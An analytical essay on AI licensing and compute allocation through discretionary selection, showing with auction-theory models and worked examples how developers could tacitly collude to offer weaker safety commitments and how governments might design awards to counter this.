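# Collusion risk when governments choose AI developers for licences or compute by discretionary, multi-criteria selection

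## What is being allocated, and how a beauty contest differs from an auction

In public licensing, a beauty contest is a process in which officials compare applications on several criteria and choose among them at their discretion. Several European governments chose mobile operators this way around 2000, while others auctioned the same kind of licence. Governments now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). They may want to decide which developers can train or release the most powerful models, whose model clears review first, or who gets scarce computing power, and they may care more about safety than about money.

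Applicants in such a contest may share an interest in competing less hard. If every developer promises a little less safety testing, someone still wins and they all save money. Economists have studied this problem in telephone licensing, public procurement and laboratory games, but hardly at all in AI.

### What a government can award

A licence is permission that a developer needs before training a model or before releasing one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for the United States, describes the general arrangement as approval regulation. Under it, a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The United States already regulates aircraft and medicines this way.

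Early approval is a separate prize, because when every model must wait for clearance, getting it a few months before rivals is worth money even if all are eventually cleared. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, point to the US Food and Drug Administration's fast tracks for important drugs and suggest quicker release as a reward for AI models that do more than the rules require. Timing also matters in the US government's review of new frontier models (the most capable ones), which Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described in July as still largely undefined.

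Compute, the processing power that training requires, is physically scarce. Some governments already award computing time through competitions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that only developers who join a regulatory scheme should get the latest AI chips.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and named licences for deployment, and perhaps for development, as one way to enforce them. The idea had support inside the industry, and *Certified Safe* counts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the public backers of approval regulation. Under the scheme *Certified Safe* proposes, a developer needs authorisation before any training run above a large compute threshold. During training, the regulator and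 the developer draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one, and the developer may release the model once it has met every requirement. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argued that a general regime of this sort would be constitutional in the United States.

Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026 would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and model review processes, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which considered the bill unlikely to pass. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* reported that the new department would also license AI laboratories,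 and that its secretary alone would set and update the criteria for advanced AI. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to ask Congress for the right to operate, and to ask again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. Of all these plans, it probably comes closest to a beauty contest, because Congress would vote on each company without following a formula.

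Other proposals avoid licensing developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would license the independent organisations that assess them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). As of late November, the mandatory federal proposals had not become law (Tam, *United States*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

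### Price, score or jury

A price-only auction awards the item to whoever makes the best money bid, under a rule that everyone knows beforehand. In one textbook version, each firm submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Prat and Valletti (2000), in *Spectrum Auctions versus Beauty Contests*, a paper drafted for the OECD, give an example in which a licence is worth 3 to one firm and 2 to another. Neither firm can gain by misstating its value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The first firm therefore wins and pays 2.

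A scoring auction also follows a fixed rule, but it uses a published formula to combine price and quality into one score. Prat and Valletti describe a simpler, related mechanism. Suppose the firm with the lower value is a newcomer, and the government values the benefit to consumers of a new competitor at 1.5. The government announces that it will add 1.5 to the newcomer's bid. The newcomer's bid of 2 then counts as 3.5 and beats the incumbent's 3, and the newcomer pays the incumbent's bid minus the added 1.5, which comes to 1.5. The government gives up some revenue to bring in a competitor, and anyone who sees the two bids can check the result. In a full scoring auction, the extra points depend on what an applicant promises as well as on who it is.

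In a beauty contest, a committee typically names several criteria, perhaps with weights, and a jury picks the application with the best mix. For mobile licences, the criteria might include financial resources, coverage and how quickly the applicant would build the network. For AI, the offer (everything an applicant promises to be chosen) could include fees, safety measures, investment and access for outside evaluators. Beauty contests and auctions overlap, since auctions often set minimum technical conditions and a jury may count money among its criteria.

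| | Price-only auction | Scoring auction | Beauty contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do applicants offer? | Money | Money and promises that a formula can score | Anything officials might value, sometimes including money |
| Who knows the rule? | Everyone, in advance | Everyone, in advance | Officials; applicants may know the criteria but seldom how the jury will weigh them |
| Can an applicant tell during the contest that it is losing? | Yes, if bids rise in open rounds; no, if bids are sealed | Yes, if the government shows scores between rounds; no, if offers are sealed | Usually not, since no ranking exists until the jury has met |
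| Can the winner renegotiate its promises afterwards? | Hardly, if it pays at once; more easily if it pays in instalments | The price hardly, the promises on quality more easily | Often, since conditions change and the government can seldom hold the winner to its plan |

The case for auctions starts from the government's ignorance. If officials knew what each operator could do and what a licence was worth to it, they could pick the best one and charge it the full value. Prat and Valletti argue that officials do not know this, and that a beauty contest gives applicants no particular reason to tell them. A business plan depends on a future nobody can foresee, so the winner has respectable grounds for revising it when technology or demand changes. Applicants who expect this write unrealistic plans. A payment is harder to take back than a plan is to revise, so a bid comes closer to what the bidder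 really believes.

Auctions are also more transparent. The result of an auction does not depend on who runs it, whereas two honest juries can rank the same applications differently. Discretion leaves room for favouritism, where an official bends the selection criteria towards a particular applicant, and losers who cannot see why they lost are more likely to go to court. Auctions are arguably fairer too, because when the state gives away a licence cheaply, the winner's shareholders keep its value.

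The usual argument for beauty contests is that they can weigh aims that money does not measure. Prat and Valletti reply that a government with such an aim should state it and then write it into the licence conditions or add it to the bids. This is a good answer where officials can specify the aim in advance, but Prat and Valletti concede that direct bargaining may work better when the thing for sale is very difficult to define. That concession matters a great deal for AI safety, because officials who cannot yet specify what they want have an honest reason to seek discretion. *Certified Safe* lists among the main obstacles to its own scheme writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably demonstrate each one.

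Burguet Verde (2005), in *License Allocation and Performance in Telecommunications Markets*, defends beauty contests on different ground: high auction prices can reduce what the winners later invest. In his model identical firms compete for two licences and must borrow twice, once to pay for the licence and once to build the network. With probability α demand turns out high and they repay. Otherwise the market is worthless, and the lenders share the scrap value of the equipment. Write I for the investment, B for the debt left over from buying the licence, l for the scrap value of each euro of equipment, m for the lender's own cost of capital and r for what it charges the firm. The lender breaks even when

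m = αr + (1 − α) · l · I / (I + B).

When the licence price B is higher, lenders recover less scrap value per euro of debt, so the interest rate r has to rise and the firm builds less. An auction pushes B up until the firms expect no profit, while a beauty contest leaves it lower. Burguet Verde concludes that beauty contests may be superior when the government cares little about revenue and lobbying does not waste too much. His model assumes identical firms, so it leaves out the main attraction of an auction, finding the ablest firm. He acknowledges an almost complete consensus that beauty contests do worse at that.

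Prat and Valletti, by contrast, treat the fee as a sunk cost, which a rational firm with good access to capital ignores when it sets prices or invests. The disagreement is about whether debt from the licence makes the next loan more expensive. A developer that paid for its licence in cash would largely avoid this effect, but one that borrowed for the licence and then again for its data centres would not, and might well spend less on safety staff too.

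### What may stay unpublished

Officials can keep different parts of an award secret, with different effects. An applicant may not know the criteria, such as whether officials count protection against theft of the model. It may know the criteria but not their weights, so it cannot tell whether another month of testing would raise its score more than a larger investment would. Or it may know both but not the pass mark below which officials reject an application. Each gap leaves an applicant unsure how officials will value its offer. Bornstein and colleagues assume that none of these gaps exists. In their scheme, the regulator fixes a known threshold and scores models on the same kind of data as the developers use, so a developer can predict its score before it submits.

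Even a simple sealed-bid auction hides rivals' offers. Firms that cannot see one another's bids until the contest is over cannot retaliate within it, which is why Prat and Valletti favour single-round formats where they fear collusion. Publishing the reasons for an award afterwards makes favouritism harder to hide, but it may also tell every applicant what the winner promised, which is the information cartel members would need to check on one another.

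A government can therefore publish its criteria and weights while keeping the offers sealed. It is doubtful whether hiding the criteria as well would protect it further, and one line of game theory suggests that uncertainty about the criteria can help applicants collude.

### Collusion when the offer is a safety commitment

Collusion in an auction lowers the price that winners pay. Prat and Valletti imagine two identical firms that bid in open rounds for two identical licences. One licence is worth 10 to each firm and the pair is worth 15, so a second licence adds 5. If the firms compete, each wins one licence at a price of 5. But each could instead bid 1 on a different licence. A firm that then bid on its rival's licence could expect the rival to outbid it and to push up the price of the firm's own licence. Neither firm bids again, and the government collects 2 instead of 10. This is tacit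 collusion, in which rivals hold back their offers without any agreement because each expects the others to respond to a better one. In a bidding ring, firms achieve the same result by explicitly agreeing on who will win and how to share the gain.

When applicants compete on safety commitments, collusion lets them promise less than they would if each were trying to beat the others, such as fewer weeks of testing, less access for outside evaluators or a smaller security team. The public then bears added risk instead of losing revenue, and this loss is harder to detect. Officials can compare a suspiciously low price with earlier prices, but they have no established norm for evaluator access. Similar offers are weak evidence of collusion, because developers may promise the same tests if a published standard lists them or if they believe further tests would teach them nothing.

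An applicant that expects to renegotiate its promises after winning, however, has no need to hold back on them. Holding back saves money only on commitments that cost the applicant something before the award, such as a test already run or evaluators already working inside the company, or that the government can enforce afterwards. A contest with generous promises may therefore be no more competitive than one with meagre promises.

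### Limited places and pass marks

A rationed award has fewer places than applicants, so a place given to one applicant is unavailable to another. A threshold approval is open to every applicant who meets a standard. Developers therefore have different things to coordinate about under the two arrangements.

Bornstein and colleagues put both into one economic model. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its AI model compliant, and more spending always buys more compliance. The regulator rejects any AI model that falls below a threshold. With only this threshold, a developer that valued release highly enough would spend exactly enough to meet it, whatever its rivals did, and the others would stay out. The regulator therefore adds a premium, such as a tax credit or faster release. It pairs the approved AI models at random and gives the premium to the more compliant one in each pair.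 Losers do not get their spending back, so this is an all-pay auction. With the premium, developers in the economic model exceed the threshold, and Bornstein and colleagues report that compliance rises by about 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler mechanisms.

Their prediction is an equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each applicant, in which no applicant can do better by changing only its own choice. The applicants might all prefer a different outcome that none of them can reach alone.

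An example with invented numbers shows what applicants can gain by colluding. Two developers have met the threshold and compete for one premium worth 10 to each. If each spends a further 4 on safety, each wins half the time and nets 1 on average. If neither spends more and the regulator tosses a coin, each nets 5 on average. The regulator awards one premium in either case, so the extra safety work gains the applicants nothing as a group, and they have a reason to agree not to do it. But the agreement is fragile, because either developer could break it by spending 1, win the premium for certain and net 9. Something outside the single contest has to sustain it, such as later contests in which the injured developer can retaliate, or a payment from the winner to the loser.

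Random pairing should make a ring harder to run, since its members would have to recruit nearly every applicant. That may not be much of an obstacle in AI, because *Certified Safe* predicts that there will be only a small pool of models to regulate, given the very large investments needed to reach dangerous capabilities.

Threshold approval with a fixed and published pass mark gives developers no reason to agree not to compete, because none of them loses when another tests more. But it also gives them no reason to do better than the minimum. Developers still share an interest in a low pass mark, and they can pursue it together by lobbying or by understating to the regulator what they can do.

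An approval can also become a rationed award without any change in the law. If a regulator has only enough evaluators to assess a few models at a time, early places in the queue are limited even though approvals are not. Developers who would never have competed over the standard will then compete for earlier approval.

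## How hidden preferences let applicants hold back without talking

The claim that uncertainty about the criteria helps applicants collude goes back to the European telephone licences of around 2000. Most economists preferred auctions to beauty contests for such licences, but Wambach (2002), in *Collusion in Beauty Contests*, found it unclear exactly why an auction should be better. His explanation is that a beauty contest covers many issues and the firms do not know the government's preferences, so they remain uncertain about its decision while the contest lasts, and this uncertainty lets them collude.

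Suppose two firms have both made poor offers. If they knew how the government would choose, one would know it was losing and would improve its offer. When the government's preferences are hidden, both still have a chance of winning. Each may prefer to keep that chance rather than start a bidding war that would use up most of the profit, so they can both hold back without talking to each other.

Fugger, Katok and Wambach (2016), in *Collusion in Dynamic Buyer-Determined Reverse Auctions*, turned the idea into a full model. They modelled companies that let suppliers bid against each other online and then choose one on price and other criteria, as is common in business purchasing. The model also applies to licences, except that applicants compete by promising more instead of by lowering their price.

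### The model step by step

A buyer wants one item, which any of several suppliers can provide. Each supplier knows its own cost, but knows only how likely each level of cost is for the others. The buyer has a hidden preference for one supplier, its favourite, and dealing with any other would cost it an extra amount h. No supplier knows who the favourite is, so with n suppliers, each puts its own chance of being the favourite at 1/n.

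The hidden preference can be small or large relative to the contract. In one example from Fugger and colleagues, a company buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of displays for a new mobile phone would pay a few hundred thousand more for a supplier whose engineers speak fluent English. In another, a company is choosing a marketing agency, and the board's liking for one agency's people and ideas might matter about as much as the whole value of the campaign. A government choosing an AI developer partly on trust is probably closer to the marketing case.

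Bidding starts at or below a reserve price R, the highest price the buyer accepts. Every supplier sees every bid and can lower its own, and the bidding ends when nobody has lowered a bid for a while. The buyer then adds h to the price of every supplier except the favourite and picks the lowest total. A supplier therefore knows it is losing if its price is more than h above the lowest rival bid, and winning if its price is more than h below, but otherwise cannot tell which.

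Suppose all the suppliers follow the same strategy. Each opens at R, the worst offer the buyer will accept, and stays there as long as its chance of winning is at least 1/n. If a rival's cut pushes a supplier's chance below 1/n, the supplier lowers its own bid just enough to restore that chance. This means bidding slightly less than h above the rival's bid, unless that would be below the supplier's own cost.

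Because of this response, a supplier gains from undercutting only if it goes so low that the rival cannot afford to follow. If it cuts its price by less than h, it has the same chance of winning but at a lower price. A larger cut would win if the bidding stopped there, but the rival then cuts its own price, and the two have equal chances again at lower prices.

The suppliers also don't need a bidding ring. Because they don't know which of them the buyer prefers, each has a chance of winning and expects a profit until the buyer decides, so none needs compensation for holding back.

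### Two developers and one licence

Suppose that a government has one AI licence to give and two developers want it. Each offers a safety commitment m, from 0 upwards, which costs the winner m and is worth m to the government, and the government can enforce it. Each developer privately values the licence at v, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The government secretly favours one of them by 30, so the other has to offer at least 30 more to win. (In the terms of the 2016 model, the price is 100 − m, the cost is 100 − v and the reserve price is 100.)

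A developer with v = 100 has the most to gain from winning and so the strongest reason to compete. If both developers offer nothing, the government picks its favourite, and this developer expects to gain half of 100, or 50.

If the developer raised its offer to 20, the government would still pick its favourite, so the developer would expect half of 80, or 40. An offer just over 30 would beat an offer of nothing whoever the favourite was. But the rival would then raise its own offer to just above 0, and each would again win half the time, so the developer would expect half of 70, or 35.

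Or it could keep raising until the rival drops out. A rival that values the licence at 20 drops out when the developer's offer passes 50, which leaves the developer a profit of 50. A rival that values it at 60 holds on until the offer reaches 90, which leaves only 10. If the rival's value is above 70, the developer would have to promise more than the licence is worth to it, so it gains nothing. Averaged over all possible rivals, its profit is

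∫ from 0 to 70 of (70 − v) / 100 dv = 70² / 200 = 24.5.

Stopping partway does not help either. A developer that plans to stop at an offer s between 30 and 100 has an expected payoff of 35 − 0.15 × (s − 30), so each further unit of commitment lowers that payoff by 0.15. If the rival offers nothing, the developer does best by also offering nothing, which gives it an expected payoff of 50. Developers with lower values have even less reason to compete. Both therefore offer nothing, and the government gets no safety commitment.

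### When holding back is an equilibrium

Proposition 1 in the 2016 model covers two suppliers and a reserve price at least as high as the highest possible cost. Write c_min and c_max for the lowest and highest possible costs, F(x) for the probability that a supplier's cost is at most x, and f for the density of F. Holding back is an equilibrium if

(R − c_min) / 2 ≥ max over p of { ∫ from p to c_max − h of (x − c_min) · f(x + h) dx + (p − c_min) / 2 · F(p + h) },

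where p is the price at which an undercutting supplier stops trying, somewhere between 0 and c_max − h. The left side is what the supplier with the lowest cost expects from holding back, 50 in the licence example. The right side is the most it can expect from undercutting. The integral covers rivals that drop out before the price reaches p. The last term covers rivals that are still bidding at p, with whom the supplier has an even chance. In the example the right side is largest when the developer stops at once, and it comes to 35.

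Fugger and colleagues show that the condition holds whenever F is concave, meaning that low costs are at least as common as high ones. For a licence, this means developers who value it highly are at least as common as those who value it little. The reason is easiest to see for a supplier with a cost of zero that has already lowered the price to p. If it cuts the price by one more unit, it loses that unit in half of the cases where the rival stays in, an expected loss of F(p + h) / 2. It gains if this particular cut drives the rival out, because an even chance of earning p becomes a certainty. That expected gain is p · f(p + h) / 2. When F is concave, F(x) is at least x · f(x), so the loss is always larger than the gain.

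Concavity also makes the threat credible, because carrying it out is in the supplier's own interest. If a rival undercuts it, the supplier does best by lowering its own bid to within h of the rival's and no further, which is what the strategy requires.

An even spread of values, as in the licence example, just satisfies the condition. The result can change if most rivals are weak. If nine in ten rivals valued the licence at close to nothing, a developer with v = 100 could raise its offer to a little over 30, drive out those rivals and expect about 66.5, more than the 50 it would expect from holding back. The most capable AI developers probably all value a licence highly, so the concave case seems more realistic for them.

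The proposition shows that holding back can be an equilibrium, but applicants may not settle on it. Each developer holds back only if it expects its rival to respond to a higher offer. If it expects no response, it will raise its own offer to just over 30 and hope to net 70. In the laboratory contests that Fugger and colleagues ran, participants held back less than the model predicts.

### More than two developers

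With more applicants, each has a smaller chance of winning, so holding back is worth less, but driving everyone else out is also harder. A middle option is to drive out one rival and then hold back with the rest. If the departed rival was the favourite, the best remaining offer wins. A developer that makes that offer therefore wins if either it or the departed rival was the favourite, which raises its chance from 1/n to 2/n, where n is the original number of applicants.

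Proposition 2 deals with this case for costs spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a reserve price of at least 100. Holding back is an equilibrium if R/n is at least as large as the best expected profit from driving out one rival, and if

h ≥ 100 · (n − 4) / (n − 2).

In the licence example with four developers, the strongest expects 25 from holding back and at most about 22.7 from driving out a rival, so all four still offer nothing. If the hidden preference is 10 instead of 30, driving out a rival is worth about 32.5 and the arrangement fails. To satisfy the inequality for h, the hidden preference has to be at least a third of the range of values with five developers, half with six and three quarters with ten. These conditions are sufficient, so some holding back may survive even where they are not met.

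Applicants may also compete a little and then stop. Fugger and colleagues work through a case equivalent to one where four developers each value a licence at 0 or 10, with equal probability, and the government has a small hidden preference. A developer that values the licence at 10 does better by offering 1, because this drives out everyone who values it at 0. It then holds back along with the remaining developers, for an expected gain of about 4.2, compared with 2.5 if it had offered nothing. An official who saw offers rise from 0 to 1 and stop might take this for competition, although the remaining developers would each pay up to 10.

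### What the government loses

The government could instead use a price-only auction with open rounds, treating each commitment as a money bid. A developer that is behind then keeps raising its offer until it leads or reaches its own value. The developer with the higher value wins and commits to roughly the other developer's value, which averages 33.3. But half the time the winner is not the government's favourite, which lowers the government's average benefit by 15, to 18.3.

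Under discretion the government always gets its favourite but never gets a commitment, so it ends up with 0. Compared with the auction, it gains h/2 by always getting its favourite and loses 33.3 by getting no commitment, so the two methods are equal when h is about 67. A government with a stronger hidden preference than that would do better to choose its favourite, even though the developers hold back. With four developers, the commitment in the auction averages 60, and discretion only matches the auction when h reaches 80.

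If the government can state its preference, it can also run a scoring auction and give the favourite a published bonus. Rezende shows in *Biased Procurement Auctions* that a buyer who can commit to a rule should usually set this bonus below its true preference, to keep the favourite under pressure. When costs are spread evenly, his formula sets the bonus at exactly half the true preference. The table applies these rules to the two developers.

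| Rule | Average result for the government |
|---|---|
| Discretion, with offers that rivals can see and answer | 0 |
| Price-only auction | 18.3 |
| Scoring auction with a published bonus of 30 for the favourite | 18.8 |
| Scoring auction with a published bonus of 15 for the favourite | 20.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from having any fixed rule at all. Getting the bonus right adds only about 2. An official who worries that a formula would misrepresent the government's preferences should weigh that error against what applicants would hold back without one.

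A minimum offer helps too. Fugger and colleagues find that suppliers have more reason to hold back when the reserve price is high, which is equivalent to a low minimum offer for a licence. If the government requires a commitment of at least 40, the two developers open at 40 instead of 0. The government then gets 26.4 on average with discretionary selection, not far below the 28.2 it would get from a price-only auction with the same minimum. But in 16% of cases both developers value the licence at less than 40, so neither applies. These figures count an untaken licence as worth 0 to the government and assume that the government knows enough about the developers to choose a sensible minimum.

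### The conditions for holding back

The argument needs four things.

- The award has to be rationed.
- The developers have to see each other's offers, because a rival cannot answer an offer that it does not know about.
- They have to be able to revise their offers before the government decides.
- None of them can know whom the government prefers. An applicant that knew it was losing would have nothing to protect by holding back.

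The two developers may still hold back when everyone thinks one of them is more likely to be the favourite, perhaps because it has worked with the government before. In the example, a developer with v = 100 prefers to hold back unless it thinks its own chance of being the favourite is below about one in four. So rumours about the government's leanings would not necessarily restore competition.

Developers applying for an AI licence can see and answer each other's offers if they announce their safety commitments in public or learn from officials what a rival has proposed. They would probably not watch each other's bids on a screen, but a consultation that lasts for months gives them plenty of time to respond. Some public buyers ordinarily do not publish the weights they give their selection criteria. Under the US federal rules that Rezende describes, an agency can buy by negotiation and compare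 bids on criteria it has specified beforehand, without announcing the weights.

The model is also simpler than a real contest, because the government's preference for each applicant is fixed and applicants compete on one number. In a real contest for an AI licence, a developer might offer more testing while its rival offers more access for evaluators, and the developer might not recognise the rival's change as a better offer that needs an answer. Applicants could then find it harder to agree silently on what holding back means. Wambach's original argument includes the many dimensions only as a source of uncertainty, and that uncertainty helps collusion.

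### Publishing the rule or sealing the offers

If the government publishes its rule, both developers know which of them is the favourite. When both offer nothing, the favourite's rival knows it will lose and raises its offer to just over 30. The favourite then knows it will lose unless it responds, and the offers rise until one developer reaches its limit. Fugger and colleagues add that a buyer could get the same effect by naming a provisional winner after each round, since the suppliers could work out its preference from that. A government could do this without publishing its reasons, as long as it had settled its preferences by then.

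Sealed final offers prevent a rival from responding to a higher offer. A developer with v = 100 that expects its rival to offer nothing can then offer just over 30, win for certain and net almost 70. A hard deadline has the same effect if last-second offers are sure to count. If they only sometimes get through, developers can still keep their offers low. In related experiments, Haruvy and Katok, in *Increasing Revenue by Decreasing Information in Procurement Auctions*, found that buyers with discretion did better with sealed offers than with open bidding.

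But sealing the offers does not remove the uncertainty, and a large hidden preference can be enough to keep offers low. In the example, a developer facing a rival that offers nothing can net v/2 by also offering nothing, or v − 30 by offering enough to be sure of the licence. It prefers to be sure only if v is above 60. If the hidden preference is 50 or more, no developer gains by making sure, so two sealed offers of nothing are an equilibrium even though neither developer can respond to the other's offer. A government with strong and unknown preferences should therefore not expect sealed offers alone to produce competition. It could also set a minimum offer, or announce enough about what it wants to reduce the hidden preference.

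The offers also have to be final. *Commitment in First-Price Auctions* (Gillen, 2019) studies a seller that receives sealed offers and may then make a counteroffer to any bidder. In theory, a high offer reveals that the bidder can afford more, so the seller asks for more. Bidders who foresee this all make low offers that reveal nothing. But in Gillen's experiment, bids were about the same with and without renegotiation. The theory still gives applicants a reason to hold back if they expect officials to call the best one in for further talks.

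An auction with a fixed rule is still open to some kinds of collusion. Firms bidding in open rounds for several licences can divide them among themselves, as in Prat and Valletti's example of two identical licences. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, blames poor auction design in some European countries for helping firms to collude and for failing to attract new entrants. Revenue from the third-generation mobile licences ranged from 20 euros per person in Switzerland to 650 in the United Kingdom, although the licences were worth about the same.

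### When the government cannot state its preferences

An obvious objection is that a buyer often cannot publish a rule because it does not yet have one. Fugger and colleagues consider this the more realistic case. In their experience, the manager who runs a purchase seldom has the final say, so any rule the manager announced would not be credible. Fugger (2016), in *Essays on Procurement Design*, adds that a binding scoring rule is hard to write when there are many suppliers who differ in many ways. Haruvy and Katok point out that four to six weeks can pass between the end of an auction and the announcement of the winner, perhaps because buyers cannot value quality any sooner.

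Officials who award AI licences would probably have the same trouble, especially if several agencies were involved. Applicants can hold back as long as they cannot predict the government's preference, whether the government is hiding it or has not formed one.

Fugger and colleagues suggest gathering all the decision-makers before the contest and making them agree on a scoring rule. For example, if a supplier's better quality is expected to save 3% in recalls, it should get a 3% advantage on price. This works for recalls because a company has data on what they cost. For AI safety, officials could perhaps score things they can count, such as weeks of access for outside evaluators, but nobody has comparable data on how much harm a week of access prevents.

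When a full rule isn't possible, Fugger and colleagues advise buyers to tell suppliers at least which attributes count and who will decide. Their two-supplier model gives only weak support for this advice. If the hidden preference is 1 instead of 30, the strongest developer in the licence example still holds back, because it expects 50 from doing so and 49.5 from raising its offer to 1 and stopping. But the difference is now only 0.5, so a small doubt about the rival's response could lead it to compete. With four developers, as shown above, reducing the hidden preference from 30 to 10 breaks the equilibrium.

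Rezende models a buyer that cannot commit to any rule and may keep bargaining after the bids are in. Each of two sellers lowers its price only when it knows it would otherwise lose. If the sellers know the buyer is withholding its preference, the bidding breaks down and prices stay very high, whatever the sellers' costs, so the buyer does best to disclose everything it knows. Rezende also finds that the buyer can be better off not learning its preference at all, because once the sellers know who is ahead, the favourite can charge for its advantage. A government that cannot yet tell two developers apart might therefore do well to treat them as equals and choose whichever offers the larger commitment.

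Some theory, however, supports secrecy. In *Transparency in Buyer-Determined Auctions*, Stoll and Zöttl find that whether a buyer should conceal or disclose information about quality depends mainly on how much it values quality, and that concealment becomes more attractive the more it does. A supplier that does not know it is well ahead on quality will compete as though the contest were close. But Stoll and Zöttl assume that each supplier responds as best it can to the others' final bids, with no threat of retaliation. Secrecy can therefore help a government if applicants behave that way, but can hurt it if they watch and respond to each other. The latter seems the safer assumption when there are only a few developers and they expect to compete again.

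The best argument for discretion is that it can encourage suppliers to keep promises that no contract can enforce. In *Trust in Procurement Interactions* (Fugger, Katok and Wambach, 2019), two suppliers bid for a contract, and the winner then chose how much quality to deliver. Some buyers could accept only the lowest bid or reject both, while others could also choose the higher bid. Buyers who could choose paid more, but they got better quality and made more deals, apparently because suppliers responded to a good price with good work. Much of AI safety may be similarly hard to enforce, since a licence can require a certain number of tests but can hardly require a developer to look hard for problems. However, the bids in that study were sealed. A government can decide what it values after the offers are in and still prevent developers from seeing and responding to each other's offers.

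## Bidding rings, compliant officials and standards set by comparison

Officials' hidden preferences help applicants who hold back without talking to each other. They are less useful to a bidding ring, whose members agree beforehand on who will win and so need to know how officials will choose. Members can get that certainty by bribing the official who writes the criteria. Even when there are places for everyone, developers can gain from colluding if the government bases each developer's requirements on what the others achieve.

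### What a bidding ring has to do

A ring has to choose a winner, divide the gain and deter cheating. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, describe an arrangement for money auctions in which each member tells a go-between how much it values the item. The member that reports the highest value bids as usual, and the others bid too little to win. If that member wins, it pays the ring the second-highest reported value minus the auction price. Every member receives an equal share of what the ring expects to collect.

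Suppose three ring members value a licence at 80, 60 and 30, nobody else bids and there is no minimum price. If they competed, the first member would pay the government 60. In the ring, it pays the government almost nothing and pays the ring 60. No member gains by lying about its value. If the second member reported 90, for example, it would win the licence but owe the ring 80, which is more than the licence is worth to it.

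Whether ring members keep to their agreement depends on the auction format. In open bidding, the designated winner can outbid any challenger up to its own full value, so no other member gains by bidding against it. With sealed bids, a member can profit by cheating. *Preventing Collusion between Firms in Auctions* (Salmon, 2003) gives an example in which the winner pays its own bid. Ring members A and B value the item at $80 and $60 and face one outsider, whose value could be anything from $0 to $100. If B stayed out, A would bid half its value, $40, against the outsider. But B can work this out and bid $41. To be safe from B, A would have to bid so much that the ring would hardly be worth having. A ring that faces sealed bids therefore needs a way to punish cheats later, in another auction or in other business.

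The winner may also refuse to share. Marshall and Marx describe three companies that agreed, before a US government timber sale in March 1985, that one of them, Astoria, would win and divide the logs with the others. Astoria won, but the agreed division never took place. The head of one of the other two companies became the government's main witness at the trial.

Collusion is harder when the award is unpredictable. In the earlier example, two developers offer safety commitments for one licence, and the government secretly favours one of them by 30. The first developer values the licence at 80 and the second at 60. The ring wants the first to win, so the second makes a token offer of zero. If the first also offers zero, it loses whenever the government favours the second. To be certain of winning, it has to offer a little over 30, which uses up much of what the ring hoped to save.

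The second developer could stay out, but a contest with one applicant looks suspicious and the rules may not allow it. Russian auctions of oil and gas leases required at least two registered bidders. Marshall and Marx report that many two-bidder auctions seem to have had only one real bidder, which had registered twice or arranged for an agent to register. Sham registration works in a money auction because the sham bidder can choose not to bid, but a sham application for a licence might win.

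The members also cannot work out a fair payment, because they do not know which developer the government favours and so cannot tell how much they have gained. If the government favours the first developer, it could have won a competitive contest by offering about 30, so the agreement has saved it almost nothing. If the government favours the second, the first would have lost a competitive contest, so the agreement has won it a licence worth almost 50 more than its offer costs.

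Discretionary selection also makes it harder for a ring to detect members who break its agreement. If a developer other than the ring's chosen winner is selected, it may have secretly improved its offer, or the officials may have preferred it anyway. If the ring punishes every unexpected win, it will sometimes punish a loyal member, but ignoring such wins encourages cheating.

Tacit collusion avoids most of these problems because it needs no designated winner and no payments, and an explicit ring can do without them too. *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) shows that a ring whose members cannot pay each other can do no better than submit identical bids. In a beauty contest, that would mean agreeing on the same poor offer and letting the officials pick. Hidden criteria may not hinder such a ring, since they mainly hinder rings that want to choose their own winner.

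### What officials can usefully withhold

Economists who recommend secrecy against rings usually mean withholding information other than the selection criteria. Marshall and Marx propose withholding the bidders' identities. They study price-only auctions of a single item, in which each bidder registers under a number. They assume that only a winning member has to pay into the ring, as in many prosecuted rings. If the auctioneer does not reveal who has registered, and the bidding does not show which number is ahead, a member can secretly register a second number, win with it and pay the ring nothing. The other members foresee this, so the ring can no longer secure the full gain from colluding.

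This defence has limits. If the auction shows which bidder number is ahead, ring members can keep bidding up to their own values against any number they do not recognise, so a cheat gains nothing. If the ring can collect payments from members whether or not they win, hiding identities does not help at all. The defence would also be difficult to use for AI licences, because there are only a few leading developers and officials want to know whom they are trusting. A developer could hardly apply a second time under another name.

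Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues (2020), in *Collusive Market Allocations*, consider withholding the bids and the award price. In their model, two suppliers compete repeatedly for two buyers' contracts and collude by taking one buyer each. Each supplier bids the reserve price for the other's buyer, so it wins that contract only when the other cannot profitably supply at that price. One supplier can invite the other to collude without talking to it, by bidding exactly the reserve price for one buyer's contract and leaving that buyer to its rival.

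The invitation only works if the rival notices it. The table applies their reasoning to sealed auctions in which the winner receives the price it bid. It assumes that the designated supplier can profitably supply at the reserve price 80% of the time.

| What the buyer publishes | Chance that the rival notices cheating | Chance that the rival notices an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| All bids | 100% | 100% |
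| Only the winning price | 100% | 20% |
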